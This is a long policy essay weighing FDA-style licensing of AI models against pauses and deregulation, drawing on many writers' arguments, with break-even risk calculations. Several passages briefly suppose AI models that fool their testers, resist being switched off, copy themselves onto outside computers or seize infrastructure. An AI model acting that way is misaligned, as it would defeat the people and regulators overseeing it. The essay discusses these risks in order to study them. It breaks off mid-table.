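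A temporary ban on AI may be hard to end. In a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett pointed to bans that began as temporary and became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and several on genetic engineering. Nora Belrose, also in the debate, feared that a world government strong enough to enforce a ban on AI could become a permanent tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe in itself. Alexander thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail by doing too little. He took Barnett's worry more seriously, writing that people a century ago would have been surprised to learn that California could effectively ban building houses.

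The argument from irreversible mistakes also applies to few of the models that a licence would cover. A company can switch off a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The danger begins with the first model that could stop the company from switching it off, and nobody knows which model that will be. Yudkowsky therefore wants to draw the line early, and compares further progress to dancing across a minefield.

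An agency that approves models one by one can't draw a line like that. It has to recognise a dangerous model from its test results, and Yudkowsky fears that such a model would pass. Alexander saw the same problem in 2023. He thought FDA-style regulation could be worse than a complete stop if a model could fool its examiners, or do harm from the test computer before they reached a decision. If mistakes can't be corrected, that is a better argument for a halt than for a licence.

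### An FDA for AI because the FDA is slow

Another LessWrong contributor took Alexander's criticism of the FDA as a reason to want a similar agency for AI. The contributor believed that alignment research had failed and that humanity's chance of survival was close to zero, and so proposed lobbying for "An FDA for Artificial Intelligence". The aim was to stall AI, and the contributor argued that regulation "excels at stalling growth", even though it has a terrible record of making people better off.

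The contributor therefore argued that the law should be as vague and burdensome as possible. It could address every politician's concerns, from lost jobs to discrimination, and the contributor suggested forbidding companies both to discriminate against non-binary gender identities and to promote them. Filling in forms would leave engineers less time to build a superintelligence. The contributor guessed that a sufficiently bloated bureaucracy had at least a 5% chance of stopping the development of human-level AI indefinitely. Even if China continued its own development, a delay of a few years would be very worthwhile in the contributor's view, and China might copy the American rules anyway.

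This position is consistent, since it relies on everything Alexander said about the FDA being true. But the delay may not slow the right people. One reader predicted that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would pay for lawyers, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the small safety group where Yudkowsky works, might break the law just by turning on a computer. Another expected the AI companies to take over the agency and use it against their competitors. Someone else thought even that might help, because a few protected companies could agree to slow down more easily than many competitors could. Supporters of the proposal would also have to campaign for a safety agency that they don't expect to make any model safe.

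### What Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Alexander support

Yudkowsky has never needed to defend an FDA for AI, because he wants a moratorium instead. In his 2023 Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. According to the libertarian contributor, he wants to use the time for a crash programme to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people can solve alignment.

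His 2026 essay describes a treaty under which governments would gather the specialised chips that train and run large models into a limited number of data centres, and allow their use only under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. He once told the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from abroad. They later added limits on chip exports.

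He admits that, as a former reader of libertarian science fiction, he can't pretend his proposal involves no force. He answers that lawful force comes from a few known sources, and that people can learn the rules and avoid it. This answers the charge that he is calling for violence, but it doesn't explain why an international body would run its data centres any better than the FDA reviews drugs, although a body that has to refuse everything has fewer judgments to get wrong.

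Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has catalogued the harm done by medical regulation and now writes mainly about AI, is also closer to supporting a pause than a licence. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he says he would be "really happy" if everyone decided to pause. He doesn't belong to the campaign group Pause AI, and he thought a pause within six months was almost certain not to happen. He still wants people to argue for one, because governments in a crisis choose from plans that already exist. He thinks someone has to work out in advance how a pause would operate and discuss it with the people it would affect.

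Mowshowitz also founded Balsa Research, a think tank that tries to loosen American rules on shipping, housing and environmental review. He sees this work as compatible with his fears about AI, and even helpful, because he thinks people who can afford a decent home are more likely to care about risks to humanity's future.

Alexander has come closest to backing an FDA for AI. His October 2023 essay summarised a debate in which David Manheim proposed a monitoring agency like the FDA. It would readily approve small models and familiar uses, but examine frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or copying themselves. AI companies would pause until governments had set the agency up, which Alexander called a "regulatory pause". A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum may have had Manheim's plan in mind when recalling, in 2026, a time "when Scott Alexander proposed regulating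 AI like clinical drugs".

He compared it with a "surgical pause", in which the leading developers stop just before they reach dangerous AI and use up their lead doing safety research. If China were two years behind, he wrote, the ideal pause would last 1.9999 years. At the end of the essay he said he was willing to consider either plan, which is much more hesitant than proposing one. He would consider a strong form if other countries joined and a weaker one if they didn't, and he didn't entirely trust the government to get it right.

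He took a similar position in a later essay on competition with China. He criticised a Colorado law that makes users of AI check it every year for "algorithmic discrimination", an idea he considered poorly defined. He was far more relaxed about the rules that safety campaigners wanted next, which were outside audits of AI companies and technology for tracking where chips are. He guessed that these might add about 1% to the burden, and readers told him this was much too low. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points out that he accepts that regulation tends to ratchet upwards.

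By April 2026 he was defending an agreement between governments to pause AI. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) is a reading of his satirical dialogue. One speaker proposes a transparent, mutually enforceable pause with China, and the other keeps answering that America can't pause alone. Some of his readers thought both governments would sign and then cheat in secret, which is a better objection than the second speaker's.

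### How much safety must a year of delay buy?

All of these positions assume that delay would prevent more deaths than it caused. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that any test of safety must also count what people lose while they wait, including faster diagnoses and better cybersecurity for hospitals. The simplest way to compare the two is to work out the break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in the chance of catastrophe that makes a delay worth what it costs:

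break-even risk reduction = lives lost to the delay ÷ lives lost if the catastrophe happens

Suppose a powerful model would save a million lives a year, and a licence delays it by one year. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the expected lives saved by the delay equal the lives lost if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. If the model would save 30 million lives a year, about half of the world's annual deaths, the delay would have to lower that chance by 0.375 percentage points.

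For comparison, suppose 200,000 people would take the heart failure pill in its first year. The pill prevents two deaths in every hundred patients, so if it were delayed by a year, 4,000 more people would die. The table shows how much the delay would have to reduce each of several possible dangers to make up for those deaths. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Product delayed by a year | Lives lost to the delay | Lives lost if the worst happens | Break-even cut in the chance of the worst |
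|---|---|---|---|
| AI model that would save 1 million a year | 1 million | 8 billion | 0.0125 points |
| AI model that would save 30 million a year | 30 million | 8 billion | 0.375 points |
| Pill that might kill every user | 4,000 | 200,000 | 2 points |
| Pill that might kill one user in 20 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 40 points |
| Pill that might kill one user in 100 | 4,000 | 2,000 | Delay can't break even |

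The drug in the last row is dangerous by any normal standard. Delaying it would still be a mistake, even if everyone knew it would kill 2,000 patients, because it would save twice as many. The people a pill might kill are also the people it might save, so only the rates of deaths and lives saved matter, however many people take it, and critics of the FDA can therefore accept a few disasters.

The AI figures are low because extinction would kill everyone, while even a very useful model would save only a small fraction of humanity each year. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, and a model that prevented all of those deaths would have a break-even figure of only 0.75 percentage points. On this arithmetic, someone can want faster drug approval and slower AI releases while applying the same standard to both.

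However, the answer depends mostly on the estimate of risk. Alexander put the chance that AI will destroy the world at about 20%. At that level, a cut of 0.0125 percentage points removes one part in 1,600 of the danger, which sounds easy. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 gets the opposite answer from the same formula, because removing the whole danger would save 800,000 lives on average, fewer than the million lost to the delay. Drug regulators don't face a disagreement like this, because trials narrow the range of plausible answers before anyone has to decide.

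People who count future generations can justify a delay at much lower risk. If extinction would also prevent the lives of 800 billion people not yet born, the lower break-even figure shrinks about a hundredfold. One supporter of faster AI development rejects counting them, arguing that this lets the welfare of imaginary people outweigh the needs of everyone alive. He compares a government that delays medical breakthroughs to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. But he concedes that his case for speed depends largely on the risk from AI being low.

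Delaying AI can also expose people to other dangers. Alexander guessed that without advanced AI, humanity has a better than even chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. Spread evenly, that is about half a percentage point a year. If a fifth of that risk is extinction that AI would have prevented, a year's delay adds 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, eight times the lower break-even figure. Alexander expects most of these dangers to take generations to build up, so next year's share should be smaller. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum also found his evidence for the decline very thin.

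A year's delay might not make anyone safer. Yudkowsky himself says that if governments shut down 5% of AI research, humanity would die slightly later, rather than suffer 5% fewer deaths. By that reasoning, a licence that delayed American releases for a year while laboratories kept training new models might not prevent any deaths.

A reader of the libertarian's post thought the amount of good research done before the danger arrives matters more than the number of years. The reader would rather have 30 years with ten million researchers than 3,000 years with only ten. Nobody would have learned anything about alignment from a one-year halt to chip production in 2003, because the models worth studying didn't exist. The reader thought the training pause requested in the 2023 open letter was the worst kind of delay. It would keep better models from safety researchers, and companies would have more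 computing power ready when it ended, so progress might jump suddenly. But the reader thought delaying a model's release for safety tests might be useful, which favours something like an FDA over a pause.

Mowshowitz finds it hard to take seriously the general argument that safety research can't progress without more capable models. He says people also tell him that the research is already progressing well, which contradicts that argument. The few alignment researchers Alexander asked in 2023 told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. If they were typical, a delay then would have given researchers time to catch up with a model they already had.

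Delay could even do harm while it makes extinction less likely. The libertarian contributor credits an example of this to Drake Thomas, who gave feedback on the post. Someone might expect the following:

| | Without regulation | With regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until superintelligence | 10 | 20 |
| Nobody solves alignment, and everyone dies | 90% | 80% |
| Someone solves alignment, and a dictatorship follows | 0% | 15% |
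| Someone solves alignment, and things go well | 10% | 5% |

If regulation doubled the chance of solving alignment but gave the solution to an authoritarian government three times out of four, the chance of a good outcome would fall by half. The contributor thinks few people who fear extinction would accept these numbers, because they consider a solution too unlikely to worry about who would own it.

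By the break-even formula, regulation is clearly worthwhile in this case. Ten years of delay would do ten times as much harm as one, which raises the required cut in the chance of extinction to between 0.125 and 3.75 percentage points, and regulation cuts it by ten points. But the formula measures only whether people are alive. Suppose the good outcome is worth 1, extinction 0, and life under the dictatorship some value *d* in between. The expected value is then 0.10 without regulation and 0.05 + 0.15 × *d* with it, so regulation is better only if *d* is more than a third. Leaving aside the ten extra years that everyone gets to live first, someone who values life under a permanent dictatorship at less than a third should oppose the regulation.

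## What did critics say about holding both views?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who had called for major reform of the FDA, thinks a regulator could make AI more dangerous, whereas the case for delaying AI rests on the assumption that a regulator would make it safer. He also wrote *Surgery Works Well Without the FDA*, so he takes the same view of government in both fields. In his 2024 essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, he doesn't deny that AI might cause human extinction, but he argues that governments have little reason to prevent it.

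### Would an AI agency repeat the FDA's failures?

Tabarrok expects politicians to neglect the risk of extinction, as they neglect public debt and climate change, because most of the loss would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election. They do gain from winning arms races and from protecting organised groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions. He cites the precedent of nuclear technology, which governments regulated strictly. The civilian industry stagnated, but governments still raced each other to build nuclear weapons. He expects governments that restrict private AI to keep building military AI as fast as they can.

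He doesn't explain why officials would ignore a disaster that would kill them too. Seth Herd, a LessWrong reader, pointed out that at least some of them care about their own lives and their grandchildren's, and that very few had yet understood the argument. On the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers objected that "amount of government" isn't a single quantity. A government can restrict OpenAI while spending heavily on military AI, so the military spending is no reason to leave OpenAI unrestricted. Mathers thought restrictions would also slow the military down, because companies do much of the basic research.

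Tabarrok's forecast also differs from economists' view that fear of blame makes FDA drug reviewers too strict. An AI reviewer would fear blame for a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous advice, but not for extinction, because no one would survive to blame the reviewer. The agency would therefore probably be strict about small, visible harms and careless about extinction. One LessWrong commenter predicted this outcome, with many rules about bias and almost none that would keep people alive. This is a serious problem for people who want the agency to identify dangerous models, but it matters less to those who only want delay, because reviews for bias would also hold up applications.

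Tabarrok cites the National Environmental Policy Act of the 1970s against the hope that campaigners could write a better law. The act makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. He considers the movement behind it about as successful as any AI safety campaign could hope to be, yet the law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so it obstructs the replacement of fossil fuels. He adds that politicians can use fear of AI for other purposes. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Blumenthal read out Altman's statement that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

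Forum member tlevin, a former libertarian, replied that one law going wrong doesn't show that most do. In tlevin's opinion, the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol worked, and Tabarrok would have to show that AI rules will turn out more like his example than like those. Another member, Mjreard, thought Tabarrok was comparing the wrong things. Germany's support for solar research in the early 2000s did a great deal of good even though its energy policy as a whole was poor, and the people who pushed for that support didn't have to back the rest. Both replies are right about the politics, but nobody can yet measure how likely a model is to escape human control, whereas lead is a known poison that a laboratory can measure.

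A reader called cousin_it asked why anyone should trust companies that can't see past the next quarter if governments can't see past the next election. Tabarrok replied that owners do care about the distant future, because it affects what they can sell their property for. A retiring farmer won't exhaust his soil in his last season, since that would lower the price of the farm. This reasoning fails for the largest dangers because, as Dean Ball argues, a company can't lose more than it is worth.

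Richard Ngo started a longer argument under the same essay by complaining that supporters of AI rules had barely thought about regulatory capture. He thought the rules the most pessimistic people want had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies. A reader who works with policy people said nearly all of them had considered such outcomes. Ngo replied that being able to name a danger isn't the same as writing a paper, or even a blog post, about it.

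Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with this kind of policy, defended regulation but conceded that capture was the most likely outcome, which he said he had told Ngo many times. He worried most about rules based on testing models and fixing their faults, because he expected the biggest companies to escape them. He preferred requiring companies to publish what their internal systems can do, and he thought a pause would be harder to capture than more complicated rules. An FDA-style licence is based on tests and fixes, so Kokotajlo shares the critics' doubts about it, although he is one of the main defenders of AI regulation.

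### An invisible graveyard for AI

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* claims that the effect of safety rules on the race would be "so small that even the sign is uncertain". He put safety testing at about $25 million, or 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested about ten times as much, so he settled on 1%.

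The blogger Rohit Krishnan thinks this misjudges how organisations work. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he estimates that Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but says it slows the business by far more than 2.5%. Alexander answered that his tenfold increase already covered this kind of slowdown, and Krishnan replied that he was describing a limit on speed, not a tax. Neither has measured the slowdown, and Krishnan accepts that Facebook's lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth the delay.

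Krishnan concludes that it is better not to risk an "invisible graveyard" unless a rule is very specific and its benefit is plain. He still supports some transparency, protection for whistleblowers and testing before release. To show how much depends on the details, he took five uncertainties, such as how hard alignment is and how fast China catches up, divided each into four levels, and asked the AI model Claude to simulate the resulting 1,024 futures. Regulation came out slightly harmful on average, though Krishnan didn't claim the result was accurate. Alexander asked whether a future in which rules slowed America by 1% had counted as heavily as one in which everyone died for lack of them, in which case the average would mean very little.

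*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* applies the beta-blocker argument to AI. It claims that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, because the model might help with medical scans, drug discovery, clinical trials and computer security all at once. It also compares the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes from discovery to approval with the 10 to 15 months that many models last. Most of the drug's time is spent on research and trials rather than FDA review, but even a ten-month review would use up most of such a model's useful life.

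The essay doesn't estimate how many people would die. An estimate like the one for beta-blockers needs several inputs that are much harder to find for a general-purpose model.

| Input | Drug | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Who would benefit | Patients with a known disease | Users of countless applications, some not yet invented |
| How many deaths it prevents | Trials measure this | Rarely measured before release |
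| What people use while they wait | Often nothing similar | Last year's model, or a rival's |
| What else delays the benefit | Doctors' habits, insurance | Those, plus separate approval for any drug or device the model helps to create |

For any one use, the calculation would be:

deaths from delay = deaths a year × (share the new model prevents − share the best available model prevents) × share of users who adopt it × years of delay

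Suppose an infection kills 200,000 hospital patients a year. Last year's model would prevent 2% of those deaths and the new one 3%, and half of hospitals would adopt the new one immediately. A three-month delay would result in 250 additional deaths. An estimate that ignored the old model would put the number at 750.

A licensing regime would delay every model, not just one. If AI saved 10,000 more lives each year than the year before, and every model waited three months for a licence, hospitals would always be three months behind and 2,500 more people would die every year. This is the best version of the graveyard argument, but it depends entirely on a rate of improvement that nobody has measured.

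The FDA, rather than an AI licence, would cause some of those deaths. In *AI and the FDA*, Alexander Tabarrok quotes Ball's prediction that AI will soon discover drugs so quickly that the agency's backlog reaches a record, and that no American will benefit until something clears it. If Ball is right, a new model could arrive three months late without delaying any of those drugs, because they would have spent that time waiting for approval anyway.

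Tabarrok expects quicker benefits from new uses for approved drugs, because doctors are allowed to prescribe them straight away. When a trial showed that dexamethasone, an old steroid, helped some Covid patients, doctors began using it within hours. Delaying an AI model that could find such uses could therefore lead to more deaths. But the doctors were responding to a trial, and they should not trust an AI's suggestion without similar evidence.

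The number also depends on whom the licence delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of decisions about releasing AI that anyone can download, in which selected defenders can get the system before the public does. The chance that a defender has it by the end of a waiting period of length τ is 1 − e^(−μτ), where μ is the rate at which these early deployments are completed. If early deployment takes six months on average, a defender has a 63% chance of having the system within six months. A licence that gave hospitals this kind of early access would cause fewer deaths than one that made everybody wait. The model takes the harm per year of delay as an input, so anyone who uses it has to supply the figure that is missing here.

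Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers superintelligence as a whole rather than counting its uses one by one. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. On this view, nearly everyone who dies while waiting is a victim of the delay, if superintelligence would have saved them.

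Researchers could estimate the deaths from delay for one medical use, ideally by comparing hospitals that got the model at different times. An estimate for all of the model's uses would rest mostly on assumptions. The deaths could still be real, but any current estimate of the total would be less reliable than even the disputed figure of 17,000 a year for beta-blockers.

### Could regulation make extinction more likely?

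In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn tells four short stories about AI regulation going wrong. The stories are meant to illustrate patterns rather than predict events, but 1a3orn strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes.

In one story Alice, a safety engineer, suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to work instead on the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, which breaks a fairness rule. Congress wrote the rules before anyone had invented the technique that worries her. The law clearly makes things worse, but a company with no regulator might well have stopped her too, because she has already spent two months looking for the danger, a colleague has spent another, and her manager's boss lost patience weeks ago.

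In another story, a laboratory wants computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work. The agency refuses, although it approves huge requests from military contractors, whose applications fit its forms. Even if a law exempted small or harmless experiments, someone would have to decide which ones were harmless, and an agency that finds large firms easier to understand would probably trust them more.

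In 1a3orn's third story, a hit film about extinction frightens the United States into shutting down its AI companies. Researchers move to countries such as India, and within one to four years the technology is back where it was, but in places where people care less about safety. The argument applies to a national ban rather than to approving models one by one, though a slow enough licence would have a similar effect. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that dropping safeguards is no safer. If each country does so for fear of falling behind, the race itself becomes the danger, and he thinks national security calls for stronger rules.

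The last story is the most damaging to the case for a licence. In it, a law requires permission to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, so useful open models disappear. Everyone has to buy from three companies, which come to produce more than half of American manufactures by value and more or less run the country. Dunlop replied to the fear of monopoly that training already costs too much for small firms. That doesn't help here, because people who download an open model don't pay to train it. Regulators can't recall a dangerous open model if the licence permits such models, but forbidding them gives the largest companies more power.

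A LessWrong commenter responding to the proposal for an FDA that would stall AI agreed with Alexander about the FDA and expected an AI agency to do worse. The commenter argued that regulators at least understand medicine, while few members of Congress could follow an explanation of how an AI might acquire goals its makers never intended. The commenter also expected deliberate abuse of state power, arguing that a cruel government that controlled a powerful AI could cause enormous suffering, and that democracies might behave no better if they feared a rival would get one first.

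The proposal's author replied that regulators do harm by obstructing production, and that the AI licence was meant to obstruct it. If Pfizer were about to make a pill that would wipe out humanity, the author wrote, "the FDA is your best friend". Another reader added that a regulator can only slow things down and cannot seize a model and run it. That is true of the FDA but less so of the strictest AI proposals, which would give officials access to models during training.

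Readers of Maxwell Tabarrok's essay disagreed about whether regulation or free development was more likely to lead to tyranny. One expected a "selective pause" that stopped ordinary developers while powerful institutions continued in secret. Wei Dai, who says he has arguably lived under totalitarianism, thought AI itself makes tyranny more likely and supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent it.

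### Does every generation think its technology is the exception?

Robin Hanson, whose remark about the FDA had prompted Yudkowsky's comments in 2008, opposes a pause on AI for much the same reason he objected to slow drug approval. In *This Time Is Always Different* he points out that the past few centuries brought many huge changes, and that nearly every one was unprecedented in some respect. The people who feared each change had usually welcomed earlier ones, and could describe a plausible disaster. They often blocked the change in some region for a time, and on average this went badly for the region. Hanson therefore wants concrete reasons to think AI is unusually bad compared with these earlier changes.

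One critic regards AIs as humanity's descendants, because their makers train them on human writing and so pass on human values. People accept that their descendants will disagree with them and eventually win, and he thinks they should accept the same from AI. He would use insurance for lost jobs and some legal liability for the worst cases. He rejects a pause partly because he knows of no committee with the power to hold back a big change until it seemed good and then allow it. He says such bodies have usually kept blocking.

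The FDA is a counterexample. It holds back every new drug until it is satisfied with the evidence, and it approves dozens a year. Hanson could reply that a single drug isn't a big change. That would be a good reply to someone who wants to halt AI as a whole, but a licence for individual models would work much more like the FDA.

The historical record he cites also has gaps. One reader argued that when the opponents of a change are right they usually win, so the disasters they prevented never appear in the record. Another noted that regions which blocked a change could see what they were missing from their neighbours, whereas a worldwide pause would leave no such comparison. A record kept by survivors also could not include a technology that killed everyone.

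Hanson admits a risk that AIs will kill their ancestors, but says it is "hardly something to expect". He explained to a reader that expecting an event means giving it a chance above 50%. Someone who accepts the break-even calculation can agree that the risk is no higher than 50% and still want a delay, because a far smaller risk would justify one.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes a related argument, comparing a pause on AI today with a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies. It grants that human extinction is a new kind of risk, but argues that major technologies have always destroyed the world as people knew it and created another. The comparison with electricity shows how much technological progress a pause could delay. The second point is weaker because people survived the changes electricity brought and could adapt to them, which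 would be impossible after extinction.

### Free-market groups

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson rejected the analogy with the FDA soon after the 2023 Senate hearing. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, they argue that a new agency makes sense only if it brings together expertise that the government lacks. AI has uses in every industry, they say, and the agencies that regulate fields such as transport and medicine already employ the people who understand the risks there. An agency for all uses of AI would have to become a small copy of the whole government. They would instead look at each use separately and strengthen existing agencies where they fall short.

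This argument works well against Tutt's idea of an agency for algorithms in general, but less well against the later proposals for frontier models. A model's ability to copy itself onto outside computers doesn't depend on what its customers do with it, and a transport regulator has no special ability to assess it. Stein and Dunlop's plan already leaves particular products to existing agencies.

Thierer and Chilson also expect regulatory capture, because companies that help write the rules can make them expensive for rivals. They found it telling that senators were so friendly to Altman when he asked for regulation. They add that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many formal audits would be out of date before they were finished. According to the R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer has since argued that enforcing a licence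 would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and he doubts that China would follow the same rules.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, whose authors say they also wrote the 2023 article, argues that requiring a company to get permission before releasing an AI model may violate the First Amendment, because models produce speech. This objection doesn't apply to drugs, so if the courts agreed with it, somebody could accept the FDA and still have to reject a similar licence for AI.

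Ross Marchand, who runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) that the FDA has become less willing to approve drugs. His evidence is that it approved 46 new drugs in 2025 and 50 in 2024, about as many as a decade ago, while the number in testing rose from around 11,000 before Covid to more than 14,000 from 2022. These figures don't show that the FDA has become less willing, because human trials take about seven and a half years, so few of the extra drugs could have been ready by 2025. He predicts that the same caution would be "an absolute train wreck" for AI, since officials might refuse a life-saving service on a hunch that it could someday give bad information.

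Marchand's worst case is an AI that gives harmful information, and he never discusses extinction or large-scale attacks. Thierer and Chilson mention "so-called existential risks" once, in a list of things that worried the senators. If these writers are right to dismiss such dangers, a licence would have most of the FDA's drawbacks and few benefits. But they don't explain why they dismiss them, so a reader who fears extinction will find no reason in their articles to change their mind.

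Other critics accept that the risk could be serious but want a different remedy. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid heavy rules for now but build up the government's ability to regulate well in case regulation proves necessary. Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, thinks FDA-style approval is deeply flawed but still prefers it to vetting without fixed standards. These critics could change their minds about a licence if the danger grew or the tests improved.

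### Contradictions and disagreements about facts

The criticism about incentives exposes a contradiction when someone says that fear of blame ruins drug reviewers' judgment but assumes that AI reviewers, facing the same blame, will judge well. Javorsky comes close to this contradiction because he criticises drug regulators' caution but wants a similar agency for AI. People who want the AI agency only because it would be slow avoid the contradiction.

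The graveyard argument applies to anyone who counts the patients who die waiting for a drug but ignores those who might die waiting for AI, not to people who count both groups and decide that extinction outweighs them. Those people disagree with Krishnan and the 2026 essay about how large the numbers are.

The remaining criticisms are about facts. Hanson could be wrong about AI without being wrong about drugs, and 1a3orn's stories describe what agencies might do, which logic can't settle. An exchange between Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett under Maxwell Tabarrok's essay shows how narrow such a dispute can be. Barnett estimated that a one-year pause would break even if it cut the risk from AI by about 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo accepted this for people who care mainly about those now alive, but thought that a pause just as AI reached human level would improve the odds by at least ten percentage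 points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, and doubted that anyone had explained how a pause would reduce it.

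## Would drug-style approval work on AI models?

A licence makes people safer only if the regulator can use tests to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this problem in 2024. They think the conditions that make drug approval workable may not yet exist for frontier AI, though they could develop. They take no position on whether the FDA does more good than harm, so its critics and its defenders can both use this argument.

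### Tests joined to a veto

Under approval regulation, the FDA's method, the regulator makes a company run tests and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Governments often use one of these powers without the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report certain test results, but it didn't make a model's release depend on them. Many governments require a fee or a form before a business can open, but don't require any experiments.

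A regulator's power to set tests is stronger when it can also refuse approval. A company that needs the regulator's permission has to run its tests the way the regulator wants, and it runs more of them than it would choose to, because the regulator is harder to convince than its own managers. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they will soon apply again and have good reason not to mislead the regulator. AI developers release new models often, so this incentive should work on them too.

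Drug regulators can rely on several conditions, many of which are missing or weaker for AI. A molecule has a fixed structure, so officials know what they are approving. They know which companies make drugs and when a trial is under way. They also know most of what can go wrong and have standard ways to measure it, such as blood tests for liver damage. Doctors and insurers keep most unapproved drugs out of ordinary medicine.

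### Which model did the regulator approve?

Suppose the regulator approves Heron, the imaginary model described earlier. A software firm then trains it further on hospital records, and another customer gives it a web browser. Carpenter and Ezell point out that extra training and added software can each change a model's risks, so the law has to specify when a modified model counts as a new one.

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft that he wrote alone, Carpenter (2024) warns that a broad definition would give inspectors so many products that they would overlook the dangerous ones. A narrow definition would let some dangerous models through uninspected. The problem gets worse if models learn to build other models.

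Differences between customers' versions also limit what regulators can learn from experience. If a pill damages one patient's liver, doctors learn something about the risk to every other patient taking it, but if the hospital's version of Heron misbehaves, nobody can be sure whether the other customer's version would.

A model can be dangerous even if it never gets a licence. Few people would want to steal a drug that failed its trials, but a failed model is a file that a thief can copy and run. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need permission to start a large training run or to operate the data centre where they keep the model.

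### Dangers without known odds

Carpenter's draft borrows a simple model from insurance, which amounts to this:

expected harm in a year = expected number of incidents × average harm per incident

Researchers can estimate how often the heart failure pill will cause serious harm and how severe that harm will be. If 200,000 people take it and one in 10,000 suffers liver failure, there will be about 20 cases, and doctors know roughly how many of those patients will need a transplant. Nobody has comparable estimates of how often a model like Heron would seize control of a power grid, or how many people would die if it did.

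In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but have no basis for giving them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI presents this problem and a harder one, which they call deep ambiguity, where the list is incomplete because some dangers haven't occurred to anyone. Testers tend to look for the disasters they can picture. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tested how lenders would cope with bad times, but they didn't test for a large enough fall in house prices.

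Carpenter suggests that people write detailed accounts of AI disasters that haven't happened yet, much as armies hold war games. He calls this "speculative pathology". One account might describe how a model could get military weapons, then estimate the range of possible losses. This is a good way to find things to test, but it doesn't provide the missing probabilities that the break-even calculation also needs. Carpenter also warns that being able to imagine the end of the world is no reason to choose the strictest rule.

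### Harm that crosses borders

A country can keep most bad drugs out of its pharmacies, but it can't protect its hospitals' computers from criminals abroad who use a dangerous model to shut them down. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international standards matter far more for AI than for medicine.

The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging about whether strict standards can survive laxer rules abroad. European countries long demanded less evidence than the United States did, but they moved towards the American system, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. However, AI developers could move a training run abroad much faster than Europe changed its drug laws.

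Officials also have to detect unreported models. Large training runs use so much computing power that data centre owners could report them, but detection will get harder as better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Even known developers get little supervision compared with banks. By Carpenter and Ezell's count, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

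### What Carpenter and Ezell would keep

They think the biggest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe. They still don't reject approval regulation, because drug regulators once lacked good tests too. The FDA couldn't block a new drug in 1906. Its methods improved over the next half-century along with pharmacology and statistics, and according to Carpenter, much of the modern system for judging whether drugs work was in place before Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962.

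They advise starting with lighter rules and learning from them. Developers could register their models and report incidents, while researchers improve and standardise the tests. Carpenter adds in his draft that a register would help estimate how often people build models without permission, since the cases officials catch give a minimum count. He also expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules, because companies, laboratories and professions haven't yet organised themselves around them.

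The weakness of this plan, which its proponents acknowledge, is that the worst AI disasters might leave no chance to apply their lessons. People who fear such a disaster will want strict rules before anyone knows how to write them well.

### Running a trial on a model

A drug trial and a model evaluation differ at almost every step.

| Step | Heart failure pill | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Settle what to test | The same molecule from the first trial to the pharmacy | A model that its developer updates and customers connect to new tools |
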